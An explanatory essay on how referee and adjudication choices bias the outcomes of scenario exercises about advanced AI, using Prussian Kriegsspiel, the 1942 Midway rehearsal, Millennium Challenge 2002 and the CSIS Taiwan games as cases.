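# Referee and white-cell adjudication bias in scenario exercises about advanced AI

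## What referees decide in scenario exercises about advanced AI

A scenario exercise is a game or structured discussion in which people play decision-makers and choose how to respond to an invented situation. Armed forces have run such exercises, called wargames, for two centuries. Exercises about advanced AI are a recent offshoot, in which players act as presidents, defence ministers, heads of AI companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early series of more than 30 sessions, with 3 to 70 participants, in which players tried to break up technology companies, lure away each other's researchers, spy on rivals and negotiate agreements.

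Players say what they attempt, and the referee decides what the attempt achieves. Some exercises call the referee an umpire, adjudicator, facilitator or game master. Wargamers call this work adjudication, and it covers both the outcome of a move and what each player learns about it. Nobody has rules that determine what would happen in a world with AI systems far more capable than today's, so outcomes depend heavily on the referee's judgment.

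### One turn, from order to outcome

Suppose one turn represents a year, and the player acting as US president wants the country's leading AI company to pause training its strongest model.

The turn opens with negotiation, as the president's team sounds out the company and perhaps a foreign government. Each team then commits to actions, some secret and some public. In larger military games, the players write these down. *War Gamers' Handbook* (Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues), a manual for staff at the US Naval War College, describes a "move sheet" on which a team records its actions, its reasons and the outcome it intends.

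The referee reads all the moves together. The president has ordered the pause, the company has secretly shifted some of its computing work to a data centre abroad, and the Chinese team has doubled its spending. The referee decides that the company stops its main training run, keeps a smaller one going overseas and loses ground to its Chinese competitor. This account is the ground truth, and in a closed game no team sees all of it. The president's team learns that the company has announced its compliance, and the company's team learns that its overseas run survives, but neither learns how far the Chinese project has come. The next turn starts from this new state. If the president then relaxes because the pause seems to be holding, that decision will rest on the referee's account of the previous year.

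Avin and colleagues ran games of four to eight turns, each covering one or two years, and the facilitator delivered most of the news in "world updates" between turns. In one session in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and the facilitator determined technological progress and the effects of the players' actions. The update for 2035, at the end of the session, put unemployment at 17.1 per cent and reported that press sources had confirmed the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), with assessments of its safety ranging from 25 to 75 per cent confidence.

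Organisers use several easily confused names for the people who run an exercise. The control cell runs the event. At the Naval War College the game director leads it, and its members include the sponsor who asked for the game, the facilitators, the lead analyst and the lead adjudicator. The white cell runs the game world. Its members keep track of what is true in that world, tell each side only part of it, and play anyone whom no player represents, such as a court or an allied government. The adjudication cell makes the rulings. These duties often overlap, and in a small AI exercise one facilitator may hold them all. Someone who plays the Supreme Court and also rules on whether a pause order survives a lawsuit is supposed to be neutral but has considerable influence. The wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin counts adjudicators among the players.

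### Five ways of ruling

*Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, published by CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, separates two questions: how much of a ruling comes from the referee staff rather than the written game system, and how much depends on chance. Dice don't show that a game is strict, though people often take them that way, because a referee who rules by judgement can still roll a die and a rulebook can fix an outcome without one.

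In rigid adjudication, written rules, tables, dice or a computer model determine outcomes. A rulebook might state that a president's order to a private company takes effect on a roll of three or more, and the referee would read off the result. In free adjudication, the referee hears the president's plan and decides what happens. Burns and colleagues compare rigid adjudication to chess and free adjudication to judging an art show. They say the rigid method has less adjudicator bias, while the free method is more flexible. Their own department often uses free adjudication because games about campaigns and strategy depend more on expert judgement than on prescriptive rules. According to OpAnalytics, a teaching website on military analysis, free games do have rules, but they are so complicated that hardly anyone could write them down, and applying them depends on the umpire's judgement.

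Semi-rigid adjudication lies in between, and Burns and colleagues define it in two ways. Their main text describes it as a blend of fixed rules and judgement. In their glossary, the rules produce a result, which the lead adjudicator may then modify or overrule. These definitions differ more than they seem to, because the lead adjudicator can change any outcome under the second, while a blend can leave some outcomes to the rules alone. The blend is the more useful sense, with rules settling some outcomes and judgement settling the rest.

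Two other methods involve more people. In an expert-panel ruling, several specialists who are not playing agree on the outcome. For the pause order, they might be a constitutional lawyer, a former laboratory manager and a security official. In a consensus ruling, the participants argue openly, sometimes ending with a vote or a die roll. One form of this is the matrix game, developed by Chris Engle. Under the procedure described in OpAnalytics' *Adjudication*, background notes for a 2020 wargaming course in Canberra, the player who wants the pause to work argues for it and the others argue against it. The umpire then assigns probabilities based on the strength of the arguments, and a die roll determines the outcome. One person still sets the odds, although the players have to find them acceptable.

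Most exercises mix these methods. A table may determine how fast a ship moves, while the players agree among themselves on the result of a political manoeuvre. An exercise about AI may have strict rules for research progress and none for how a parliament responds to it, so it helps to ask how each kind of outcome was decided.

### From dice to free umpiring in Prussia

In 1812 King Frederick William III of Prussia sponsored the introduction of a wargame (*Kriegsspiel*) designed by Georg Leopold von Reiswitz. Two teams of officers in separate rooms gave written orders to an umpire, who applied the rules and could forbid unrealistic moves. In 1824 Reiswitz's son replaced the game board with a topographical map. He also added dice and combat tables, which gave the result of each throw according to the troops, range and terrain. About fifty years later, Prussian officers argued over whether umpires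 should rely on tables or on their own judgement.

Schuurman (2019), in *A Game of Contexts*, traces the growing dissatisfaction with these rules and tables after Prussia's wars of 1864 to 1870. In 1873 Klemens Meckel, a lieutenant who had fought in the war against France, argued that the rules got in the way of umpires who wanted to pass on their military views. He also thought that calculating losses slowed the game without making its results much more realistic, and that no table could capture the character of a particular fight. In his example, three red infantry platoons attack two blue ones across open ground under fire, and lose a third of their men before they reach blue's position. The two sides are then equal in number, so the traditional rules give red a good chance of winning. Meckel thought this absurd, because the morale of real attackers would suffer long before they had lost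 a third of their strength.

His remedy kept the dice but let the umpire adjust the odds. After each round, the umpire assessed the troops' physical condition and morale and could lower red's chances from "medium" to "small" or "smallest" before the next throw. Schuurman grants that this probably made the game more realistic but finds it hard to see how it could have sped up play.

Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a senior staff officer, went further in 1876 and dropped dice, tables and detailed rules. He modelled his game on the staff ride, an exercise in which officers conducted imaginary operations over real ground and an umpire decided the battles as he saw fit. The umpire was supposed to give the players reasons for his decisions in the evaluation afterwards. Verdy's free game was a great success, though it was less new than it seemed. His own wargame club had played in a similar way nearly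 20 years earlier, and Meckel observed that players had long been "emancipating themselves from the rules".

Critics of free umpiring objected that it needed very good umpires. Some writers of the time thought it suited the General Staff but that ordinary regimental officers might do better with the rigid game. Meckel himself had complained of uninterested and incapable umpires in the old game, where they at least had tables to guide them. The worry has lasted. Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield (2025), in *War Room*, the online journal of the US Army War College, describe a recent return to free rulings there and recall the old complaint that "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly!"

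Fixed rules and free umpiring both had merits, and both relied on judgement. When a designer gives a unit fixed numbers for strength and movement, the adjudicator needs less judgement, but, as OpAnalytics points out, the designer has to exercise it instead. The Prussians could judge from experience. Meckel had seen infantry attack, and Verdy had headed the General Staff's intelligence section throughout the war with France. No referee has lived through the arrival of AI systems that outperform their makers, so the best argument for free umpiring, that an experienced officer knows more than a table, applies only partly to AI exercises. It probably applies best to rulings about ministries and courts, where some players and referees have spent their careers.

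### The probability inside a ruling

In one of OpAnalytics' examples, a shot at a vehicle has a 12 per cent chance of destroying it, 9 per cent of immobilising it, 14 per cent of disabling its weapons and 65 per cent of doing too little damage to matter. A random number then determines the result, and anyone who thinks one of these probabilities is wrong can dispute it.

A free ruling on the pause order also depends on a probability, but the referee doesn't state it. A referee who announces that the company complies presumably thought compliance fairly likely, and would have ruled differently had she put the chance at 5 per cent. How she turns her estimate into a ruling also matters. If she always announces the likelier outcome, an estimate of 55 per cent will lead her to rule every time that the company complies, while a colleague who puts the chance at 45 per cent will always rule that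 it doesn't. If both rolled dice using their estimates, the company would comply in about 55 sessions out of 100 under the first referee and 45 under the second.

The number depends on beliefs about at least three things, the first of which is what the AI can already do. Researchers often express this as a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the company's existing model has a time horizon of one month at a 50 per cent success rate, pausing the next training run still leaves the company with a large automated research staff, and the order achieves less than the president hoped. If the time horizon is one hour, the pause stops most of what the president wanted to stop.

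Referees also decide takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A referee who expects this to take a decade will see a six-month pause as a nuisance the company can withstand. One who expects it to take a few months will think the company may lose everything by pausing, so its managers have a strong reason to cheat and its foreign competitor has a strong reason to press on.

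Finally, referees decide how governments, companies and international bodies respond to an AI development, and how quickly. For example, they decide whether a judge suspends the order within a week, or whether employees report the overseas training run. How much a response matters depends on how fast the referee believes AI will advance. A court ruling that takes eight months would be quick in a slow takeoff but too late to matter in a fast one.

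Referees may not know which considerations drive their own rulings. In an unusual example, faculty running the Army War College game asked a language model to compare two teams' plans and recommend an outcome, and in this first trial gave it no criteria. The model's output weighed risk against decisiveness and considered the integration of different kinds of forces and engagement with allies. Nobody had chosen these considerations, but fortunately Spahr and colleagues found that they generally mirrored the curriculum.

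### Bias and noise

Adjudication bias is a systematic shift in results caused by the referee's beliefs, interests or rules rather than by the players' choices. For example, a referee who believes that companies ignore governments might rule that pause orders fail nearly every time, when they would succeed more often under a reasonable alternative view. Adjudication noise is unsystematic variation between rulings on the same move, such as when a referee lets pause orders succeed in the morning and fail in the afternoon for no reason she could name.

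Adjudication can be biased even when the referee is honest. If the rules in an adjudication table are biased, the table applies that bias consistently. Burns and colleagues credit rigid methods with lower adjudicator bias, but this claim covers only the referee who applies the rules, not the person who wrote them. Interests can also bias adjudication less visibly, as when a sponsor who sits in the control cell may want a particular policy to succeed.

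Noise tends to cancel out over many sessions, but a single referee's bias remains however often she runs the game. Using 20 referees helps because some will be more optimistic about governments than others, so their individual leanings partly offset one another. Any belief that all 20 share remains in the average. Shared beliefs are a concern in AI exercises because the referees may well come from the same few research groups and read the same forecasts.

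### Judging a ruling when nobody knows the answer

Calling a ruling biased suggests that the referee departed from a correct result. Some military rulings have something close to a correct result, because US defence agencies supply detailed data on what particular munitions do to particular targets, and an analyst can check a ruling against them. No such data exist for a scenario in which a future president pauses an AI company.

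Waiting does not show what players' choices would have led to in reality, because a game departs from history with its first invented move. Nobody will ever observe what would have followed if a real president had given the order that a player gave. Some of the games that Avin and colleagues ran began in a fictional 2020, and the real versions of those years have now passed, but researchers can use them to check only the background, such as how capable AI systems had become by a given date.

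Organisers often fall back on plausibility, and the weakest version of that test requires only that players accept an outcome as reasonable. This keeps a game moving but is a poor test for bias, because a ruling may seem plausible when it merely matches what everyone in the room already believed. Avin and colleagues cite DeWeerd's 1974 finding that readers of forecasts tend to reject events that don't match their expectations, yet accept the same sort of event once it has happened.

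The paper's own safeguard is a debrief, in which the facilitator reveals the hidden state of the world and the participants record any disagreement with how actions were resolved. The paper calls this step crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and knowledge gaps. It is a good practice, but participants' roles can bias their objections too, and the player whose pause order failed has a stake in that ruling. The paper's literature review cites a 1961 experiment in which Cyert, March and Starbuck gave people the same data and got significantly different forecasts depending on the role they had told each person to play.

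Two comparisons remain, though neither can establish that a ruling was right or wrong. One compares the rulings with a stated reference, such as a published set of forecasts or a record of how firms have responded to past emergency orders. An analyst can then say that a referee lets pause orders succeed less often than the reference implies. The reference might be mistaken, but readers can see it and argue about it. The other comparison gives the same move, with the same ground truth, to a second referee who does not know the first one's decision. A gap that persists over many moves shows that results depend on who is ruling. It does not show which referee is closer to the truth, and two referees who agree may share an error. Burns and colleagues quote an older complaint that wargaming lacks criteria for telling whether a game is flawed. For games about the future, criteria can't go much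 further than these two comparisons.

### Premises and purposes

Some apparent referee bias comes from the scenario's premises, which are fixed before play begins. Burns and colleagues give the example of a country that stays neutral throughout a conflict. Avin and colleagues adopted fairly rapid technological progress as a premise because role-play works best when effects are large and uncertain, a fast timeline makes the session more dramatic, and decision-makers will need preparation if transformative AI arrives within decades. They acknowledge that experts disagree about the timeline and say that they stress this bias in every debrief.

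If an exercise states as a premise that AI advances at a certain pace, its findings describe what players tend to do under that condition, and a reader who rejects the condition knows what to discount. When the same belief enters through rulings, nobody has stated the condition. The difference between a premise and a ruling is harder to see in world updates. If a facilitator announces in the third turn that AI systems have begun to automate AI research, and no one had fixed this in advance, the announcement is a ruling, even though the players will experience it as part of the scenario's background.

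How much harm a biased ruling does depends on what the exercise is for. The Naval War College distinguishes educational games, which help students reach learning objectives, from analytical games, which produce information for a sponsor's decisions. At the Army War College, the faculty sometimes adjusted outcomes so that students had to deal with a particular problem, such as recovering a disabled ship. This is ordinary teaching in a classroom, although it would be tampering with the evidence in an analytical game. The danger in a classroom is that students learn a false lesson. Meckel feared this when he wrote that the old rules gave young officers a "world of illusions". An official who has practised a pause order five times and seen it work each time may trust it too much.

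Biased rulings in analytical games mislead people who did not take part. A report may state that governments failed to slow the race to advanced AI when in fact a referee made each attempt fail. The *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, therefore recommends rigid rules, algorithms and the most realistic data possible for analytical games. AI exercises can seldom follow that advice because they lack the data, and many of them have more than one purpose. Avin and colleagues wanted theirs both to train professionals and to explore possible futures. A facilitator with both aims may speed up a crisis because the players will learn more from it, and the faster crisis then appears in the session's record as if it were evidence of how AI crises unfold.

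## Written rules and who can change them: Midway, Millennium Challenge 2002 and the CSIS Taiwan games

The French advice to use rigid rules in analytical games depends on people following the rules even when they dislike the result. A Japanese admiral overruled the dice in a well-known military game in 1942, and American exercise controllers overruled a computer simulation in another in 2002. In a later set of games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the designers kept their combat rules fixed and changed their assumptions openly.

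*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel 2006) explains why overruling matters. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues that when a game runs strictly by its rules, an analyst can work backward from the outcome to the decisions that caused it, as a historian would with a real battle. When umpires and directors control the flow of play, they may decide that a situation has to arise by a certain point, and then work out what must have happened to produce it. Rubel thinks such games can expose defects in a plan but can't show who would win. If the controllers of a rule-bound game start working backward from a chosen situation halfway through, its outcome can't show who would win either, and a reader of the final report may never learn that they did this.

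### The carriers at Midway

In early May 1942 the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet held war games to rehearse its coming operations, including an attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. The best-known account is in *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan* (1955), by Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, two former Japanese naval officers. During the games, American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers. Okumiya, who was umpiring, threw dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits and sunk the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, reduced the nine hits to three, so that only Kaga sank. Kaga then reappeared in the next part of the games.

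Historians often cite this as a case of "victory disease", the overconfidence that followed Japan's early successes. Rubel disagrees. He says the dice had produced a highly improbable hit by bombers in level flight, which generally did badly against ships, and that the umpires were right not to let luck decide. The real battle supports him on the bombing. American B-17s from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers from high altitude and hit none of them. Dive-bombers from the American carriers sank them.

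Rubel met the same problem in a board game that students played at the Naval War College. A weak Red (opposing) force needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit, but it rolled so well that it crushed a larger Blue (friendly) fleet. The chance of five hits in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. Rubel doubts that the human errors and strokes of brilliance that the die stood for would coincide even that often. An analyst who could run the game a thousand times would recognize the result as a fluke, but most wargames run only once.

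This argument supports using more accurate odds more than it supports changing a result after the dice are thrown. If the table overrated level bombers, Ugaki's staff could have corrected it before play. Officers who wait for the result tend to notice only the errors that hurt them. Suppose two sides are evenly matched, and a senior officer reverses half of his own side's defeats as implausible but none of its victories. His side now wins 75 games in 100 instead of 50, even if he can defend every reversal. An impartial officer would also strike out his own side's lucky hits. Fuchida and Okumiya write that the rulings on air combat were adjusted too, and always in Japan's favour. If so, Ugaki's ruling on the carriers was reasonable by itself but belonged to a biased series.

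The account calls for some caution because, although Okumiya had first-hand knowledge, he was also the umpire whom the admiral had overruled, and the book appeared 13 years later, when everyone knew how the battle had ended. In *Shattered Sword* (2005), Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully found Fuchida unreliable on other parts of the battle, including his claim that the Japanese carriers were minutes from launching a decisive strike. Rubel relies on the same book, but he mentions only one restored carrier and attributes the decision to the umpires. The reversal probably happened, but the exact numbers of hits and the motives are less certain.

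Another question raised in the rehearsal probably mattered more. Someone asked what would happen if an American carrier force ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding Midway. Rubel says the planners seem to have ignored the question, because their plan depended on surprise and they had no time to start again. He thinks it should at least have led them to search more thoroughly to the northeast, where American carriers were waiting in June. Japan lost four carriers in the battle. Better combat tables would not have helped, because they apply only to moves that somebody plays.

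### What the opposing force did in 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 was far more elaborate. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it the largest joint experiment the United States had conducted, with over 13,500 service members at 25 locations. It combined live troops with simulated forces and linked 42 computer models. Its organisers wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly with better intelligence and coordinated military, diplomatic and economic pressure. The scenario was set in 2007, and Blue faced a rogue commander in the Persian Gulf region.

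Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played that commander. His after-action report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), is the most detailed account of the rulings, and the Defense Department released much of it in 2024. He wrote it as an aggrieved player and calls his assessments subjective, but he also reports the reasons the controllers gave him and quotes some of their messages.

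In the game, Blue had moved major forces into the Gulf and issued demands with a 27 July deadline. Van Riper had tried twice to open talks. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue did not react. When a second group of Blue amphibious ships came through the strait the next morning, he concluded that he had to strike first and attacked the fleet with ships, aircraft and missiles. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) says that the attack, launched partly from commercial ships, defeated the battle group in ten minutes.

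A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed the damage and judged that Blue had lost major warships and four amphibious ships. The National Interest's *19 Warships, Including a Navy Aircraft Carrier, Were 'Sunk' in 10 Minutes* gives the total found in many popular accounts. The control group, however, ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, control based its figure on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (JTF means joint task force). He says a similar gap between simulated results and official rulings persisted for air and land forces.

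Analysts later found that a fault in the models had prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval expert then removed every air-launched hit and recalculated, which saved one ship, the cruiser Antietam.

### The organisers' reply

The Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002) is the transcript of a press briefing held a month after the exercise. General Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, agreed that the fleet had been sunk but blamed the way the live and simulated forces were combined. The real ships had to stay in designated lanes near the coast. The simulation moved their digital counterparts to the same positions, where they were easy to attack, although the Navy would normally have kept them over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated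 defences because they kept firing on commercial traffic.

These are serious objections to the original result. The expert's recalculation covered only air-launched missiles, not the ships' positions or the missing defences, so nobody can say how many ships a real attack would have sunk. But according to Van Riper, control arrived at its figure of four by asking how much of the fleet the exercise still needed, and a corrected model might have given a lower figure or a much higher one.

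More broadly, Kernan replied that Van Riper had treated an experiment as though it were an exercise. Real transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, and the whole event had to fit into about 17 days. Kernan denied that anyone had settled the result in advance. In his favour, the command went forward with only two of the four main concepts it had set out to assess. Kernan said that effects-based operations, which combine military force with other kinds of national power, were not ready. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experimentation, counted the surprise attack as a failure of the new intelligence process, because Blue's staff had not seen it coming.

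The restored ships made the exercise famous, but Van Riper said more about the limits on Red. He rated how much each limit damaged the assessment of the concepts.

| When | What control did | Reason given at the time | Van Riper's grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before play | Let Blue's forces enter the Gulf unopposed | Blue could not revise its orders during the gap before the start | Moderate |
| From the start | Barred Red from significant offensive action at night, except in response to Blue | Too few staff for 24-hour play | Significant |
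| From 29 July | Gave orders to Red's staff directly, bypassing Van Riper | Blue had not prepared the way for its landings | Very significant |
| 29 July to 3 August | Refused Red's requests to use chemical weapons, then took control of where they were | Out of character for the commander, and later too secret for this exercise | Significant |
| 5 August | Had Red's troops on two of four islands surrender | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate alone, very significant with similar scripting |

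Van Riper writes that after 29 July, the exercise director and Blue's senior mentor decided the main battlefield conditions. Control ordered Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to turn the defences off if that didn't work.

The ruling on chemical weapons shows how hard it can be to identify the reason for a decision. The exercise director told Van Riper that using them did not fit the commander's personality. Van Riper replied that the description he had received clearly allowed it. Three days later, control said that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. At the briefing, Kernan explained that the troops did not have the aircraft for long enough to wait for the contamination to clear. All three explanations may be true, but an outsider can't tell which one decided the ruling.

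The control staff's beliefs also entered the exercise through its models. Red's commander sent his most sensitive messages by courier and had airfield towers signal with lights to avoid interception. But the staff who modelled Blue's attacks on Red's communications assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. They gave up the assumption only after detailed briefings. If nobody had challenged it, a computer would have applied it to every attack.

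Van Riper concluded that the exercise had followed a script to a Blue victory, and that the command could present it only as training that had perhaps helped develop some procedures. In its final report, the command also conceded that controllers had constrained Red to the point of scripting the end state, which ensured Blue's victory. Kernan's denial is therefore hard to accept as it stands, though he may have meant only that nobody planned the script from the beginning.

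A scripted battle can still produce some valid findings. Kernan said of one late raid that he cared less about whether Blue won than about how quickly its commander could gather information and plan. Rubel similarly notes that the combat in a wargame is simulated, but staff officers really do talk, misunderstand each other and issue orders, and researchers can treat records of that behaviour as experimental data. Millennium Challenge could therefore provide tentative evidence, from a single trial, about planning on a shared computer network, but it could not show that the new concepts would defeat an enemy quickly.

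### Bosses, senior players and sponsors

Kernan had brought Van Riper in because he was controversial, and the organisers argued with him in public. Pressure on a game is usually less visible. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) identifies three groups that can damage a game: the director's own superiors, the senior players who lead each team, and the sponsor. He named them after the witches in *Macbeth* because a director who follows their advice may do well for a while and then fail.

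He gives two reasons for resisting them. Senior people are seldom experts in game design, and those who once were have usually spent years managing instead. They also have a conflict of interest, since they may want the game to support an answer they already favour. Downes-Martin cites the physicist David Goodstein, who found three risk factors in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The culprits thought they knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in fields where nobody expects to reproduce an individual experiment precisely. Downes-Martin thinks all three may apply to people with a stake in an important wargame.

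In one major game he saw, a senior leader in the director's organisation and the sponsor's representative forced through changes during play, over the director's objections. Analysts could no longer relate events before the changes to events after them, and the sponsor lost information he needed. In another, the director lacked the skill and courage to stop a retired three-star officer, who was leading a team, from redesigning the game as it ran. The redesign damaged the results meant for a serving four-star officer.

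A game's directors can also distort its results without changing a combat rule. Rubel observed the Naval War College's Global War Game in 2000, when a small group of experts inside the control team played the national leadership. Pressed by the game's directors, they made quick, aggressive decisions, which let the commanders below them strike first and win overwhelmingly. The official assessment concluded that the game had shown the value of fast, networked command. Rubel thinks the game could not support that conclusion because the leadership had behaved so unrealistically. AI exercises face the same danger when the white cell plays a legislature or a head of government, since how quickly it decides may determine everything that follows.

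Downes-Martin's main remedy is a long conversation between the director and the sponsor before anyone designs the game. The director asks in person what the sponsor wants, why he wants it, why he doesn't have it already, and when he will leave his post. The third question helps bring out hidden agendas and earlier failures. Downes-Martin once insisted on meeting a sponsor whose staff had already told him the top priority, and the sponsor flatly contradicted them. He also advises directors to recruit senior players only on condition that they play the game as designed. If the director's superiors still order a change, the director should carry it out and record in the final report who wanted it and how it affected the results.

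His evidence comes from his own career, and he tells it from the director's side. He doesn't say how often such interference happens, and the people he criticises might describe it differently. He accepts that directors can also have conflicts of interest, and proposes to remove them with independent funding, superiors who back the director, and no career stake in the outcome. Those measures address at most two of Goodstein's three risk factors. A well-funded, independent director can still be sure of the answer in advance, which is probably the most common of the three risk factors in games about advanced AI.

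### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham describe a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 in *The First Battle of the Next War* (January 2023). They built it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and ran it 24 times. Rules determined the results of combat, rather than the judgment of anyone in the room. The team studied the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how many troops China could land, and used weapons performance data to estimate how many ballistic missiles it takes to cover an airfield. Most rules combined history with such data, and the same rules applied in the first game and the last.

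Three of the games used a base scenario, built from the values the team thought most likely. The other 21 changed one or more assumptions, making some scenarios more pessimistic for Taiwan and its partners and others more optimistic. In most scenarios the invasion failed, though the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China won the scenario in which Taiwan fought alone. In another, called Ragnarok, the team looked for conditions that would let China win even if the United States intervened.

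The base scenario assumed that the JASSM-ER, a long-range American missile designed mainly for targets on land, could also hit ships at sea, though outsiders could not be sure of this. The United States had far more of these than of the LRASM, a related missile built to attack ships, so the assumption let American bombers attack the invasion fleet in large numbers from a safe distance. When the team assumed that the JASSM-ER couldn't hit ships, the Americans used up their LRASMs early and had to rely on weapons that brought them closer to Chinese defences. The fighting then lasted longer and caused heavier losses.

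The CSIS team stated its doubtful assumption about the missile and played some games without it, so readers who doubt the missile can look at those games. Millennium Challenge also contained a doubtful assumption about a weapon, which came to light because Van Riper, Blue's opponent, went through the records. He found that Blue had fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than would have existed, even if the first batch of 50 had arrived a year early. He warned against drawing any conclusions from Blue's success in shooting down missiles.

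The number 24 can still mislead. Rubel warns against counting how often something happens across different wargames, because their designs and purposes differ. This is less of a problem when all the games share one set of rules, but the team chose which assumptions to vary and how often. If they had run more games in which Taiwan fought alone, China would have won a larger share. The invasion failed in most scenarios, but that doesn't give the probability that a real one would fail. Three runs of the base scenario are too few to establish the odds even within the game, since a side with a 30 per cent chance of winning each time would lose all three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

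The fixed rules covered conventional combat. For each scenario, the team set assumptions about whether the United States would fight and whether Japan would let it use bases in Japan, and it left nuclear weapons out. This was a sensible way to study an invasion, but designers of an AI exercise would find it harder to copy because they usually want to study governments' decisions.

### What a table needs behind it

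Anyone can inspect a written rule and apply it again, and an analyst can change one line and see how the result changes. None of this is possible when a referee rules from memory and instinct, even if her judgement is better. But a written rule also repeats its designer's errors each time it is used.

How far to trust a number therefore depends on what it is based on. Rubel is comfortable using dice for radar detection or weapon reliability, which vary by chance and which engineers can test. He is uneasy when the die also represents what people do. In his example, a missile's machinery works 99 per cent of the time, but the missile has only an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target. The 19-point difference covers things like operator error and clever manoeuvring by the target. He prefers not to use dice for parts of reality that nobody has modelled. A designer can avoid chance by comparing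 the strength of the two sides and looking up a fixed result in a table, but that result is only as good as the formula used to make the table.

If a president's pause order holds on a roll of three or more on a six-sided die, it will hold two times in three. Those odds depend almost entirely on human behaviour, such as what the company's lawyers advise and whether its engineers obey. For the missile, the designer could at least start from tests of the machinery. For the pause, there is no series of past contests over advanced AI from which to derive the odds, and no historical case like Normandy to study. Some parts have partial precedents, such as how quickly courts have suspended emergency orders, and a designer could use these and say so. The rest would be the designer's opinion expressed as a number. It is still worth writing down, because a player who thinks the order would hold only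 one time in three can ask to see the game run with those odds.

Designers who set odds by opinion should expect to get some wrong, so somebody will need the power to overrule the table. The Japanese and American cases suggest that the organisers should decide before play who may overrule a result and on what grounds, and that the same grounds should apply when the error favours their own side. If the game has to continue with a different outcome, as it did in 2002 because troops and aircraft were waiting, the final report should give the original result alongside its replacement.

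## Rulings by expert panel and by debate: the Naval War College and CNA

When a designer has no data, the odds in a table are one person's opinion, so it seems sensible to ask several people instead. The US Naval War College uses a panel of specialists who agree on outcomes during the game. CNA, a non-profit research organisation near Washington that runs 10 to 20 wargames a year for the Pentagon and the Navy, has experts argue in front of the players. Both methods reduce the influence of any single referee. They help less if the specialists know little more than the players do, or if they all believe the same thing.

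### The adjudicator as dominant player

Downes-Martin made the first of these complaints in a 2011 talk, *Adjudication: the diabolus in machina of wargaming*. He starts with ordinary attrition warfare, where adjudicators can use physics and the records of many small fights to work out what could happen when two units meet. They then settle on one of those outcomes. In what he calls a deductive game they roll dice weighted by the statistics, and in an inductive game they pick the outcome that will push the players into a problem the sponsor wants explored.

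They have no such range for a novel problem. His example is an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, which he suggests no one has ever fought. The adjudicators, advised by subject experts, must decide what could happen, then what did happen, and then who finds out. The rules for adjudicating such a game are claims about how the world works, so the adjudicators are making up the rules during play "from a position of ignorance".

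In inductive games, adjudicators steer players towards a useful problem, so they have to forecast what the players will do with the information they receive. But the sponsor wanted a game because nobody knew what players would do. Downes-Martin asks why, if the expert advisers know better, the organisers haven't made them the players. He concludes that the adjudicators are the dominant players, since they control how the game's world works and who knows about it.

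His 2013 article in the *Naval War College Review* blames unreliable results on treating adjudicators as impartial controllers and on making the players' decisions the game's main output. A report that lists only those decisions omits the moves of the adjudicators, who are the most powerful player. Its readers may learn that the American team escalated on the third move, but not that the adjudicators had just told the team an attack was coming.

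Downes-Martin thinks the decisions would be weak evidence even with perfect adjudication. He relies on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that people can't reliably say how they would have acted on different information. People also overrate their knowledge. In *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, Downes-Martin (2009) recalls a game in which several players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more novel concepts. He points out that a very new concept has few experts by definition.

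He also cites a 1999 experiment by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, in which the least competent quarter of participants rated themselves well above average. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*, argue that much of this pattern comes from how researchers analysed the scores. The players' own claims probably support his point better, though they concern players and not adjudicators.

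As a remedy, he proposes that analysts treat the adjudicators and their advisers as players and study their moves. He also proposes that they design the game around signals, comparing the message a team meant to send with the one its opponent received. Beliefs tend to survive contrary evidence, so he hypothesises that the beliefs people show in a game will also shape how they read events in a real crisis, even if they would make different decisions.

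The college tried the second part in a nuclear wargame called DEGRE 2009. For each move, analysts recorded what a team wanted to achieve, what it meant to signal, and what it believed about itself and its adversary. They then compared this with the adversary's beliefs and actions on the next move. The design did not cover the adjudicators, although Downes-Martin says it easily could have, so the part of his remedy that directly addresses referee bias remained a proposal.

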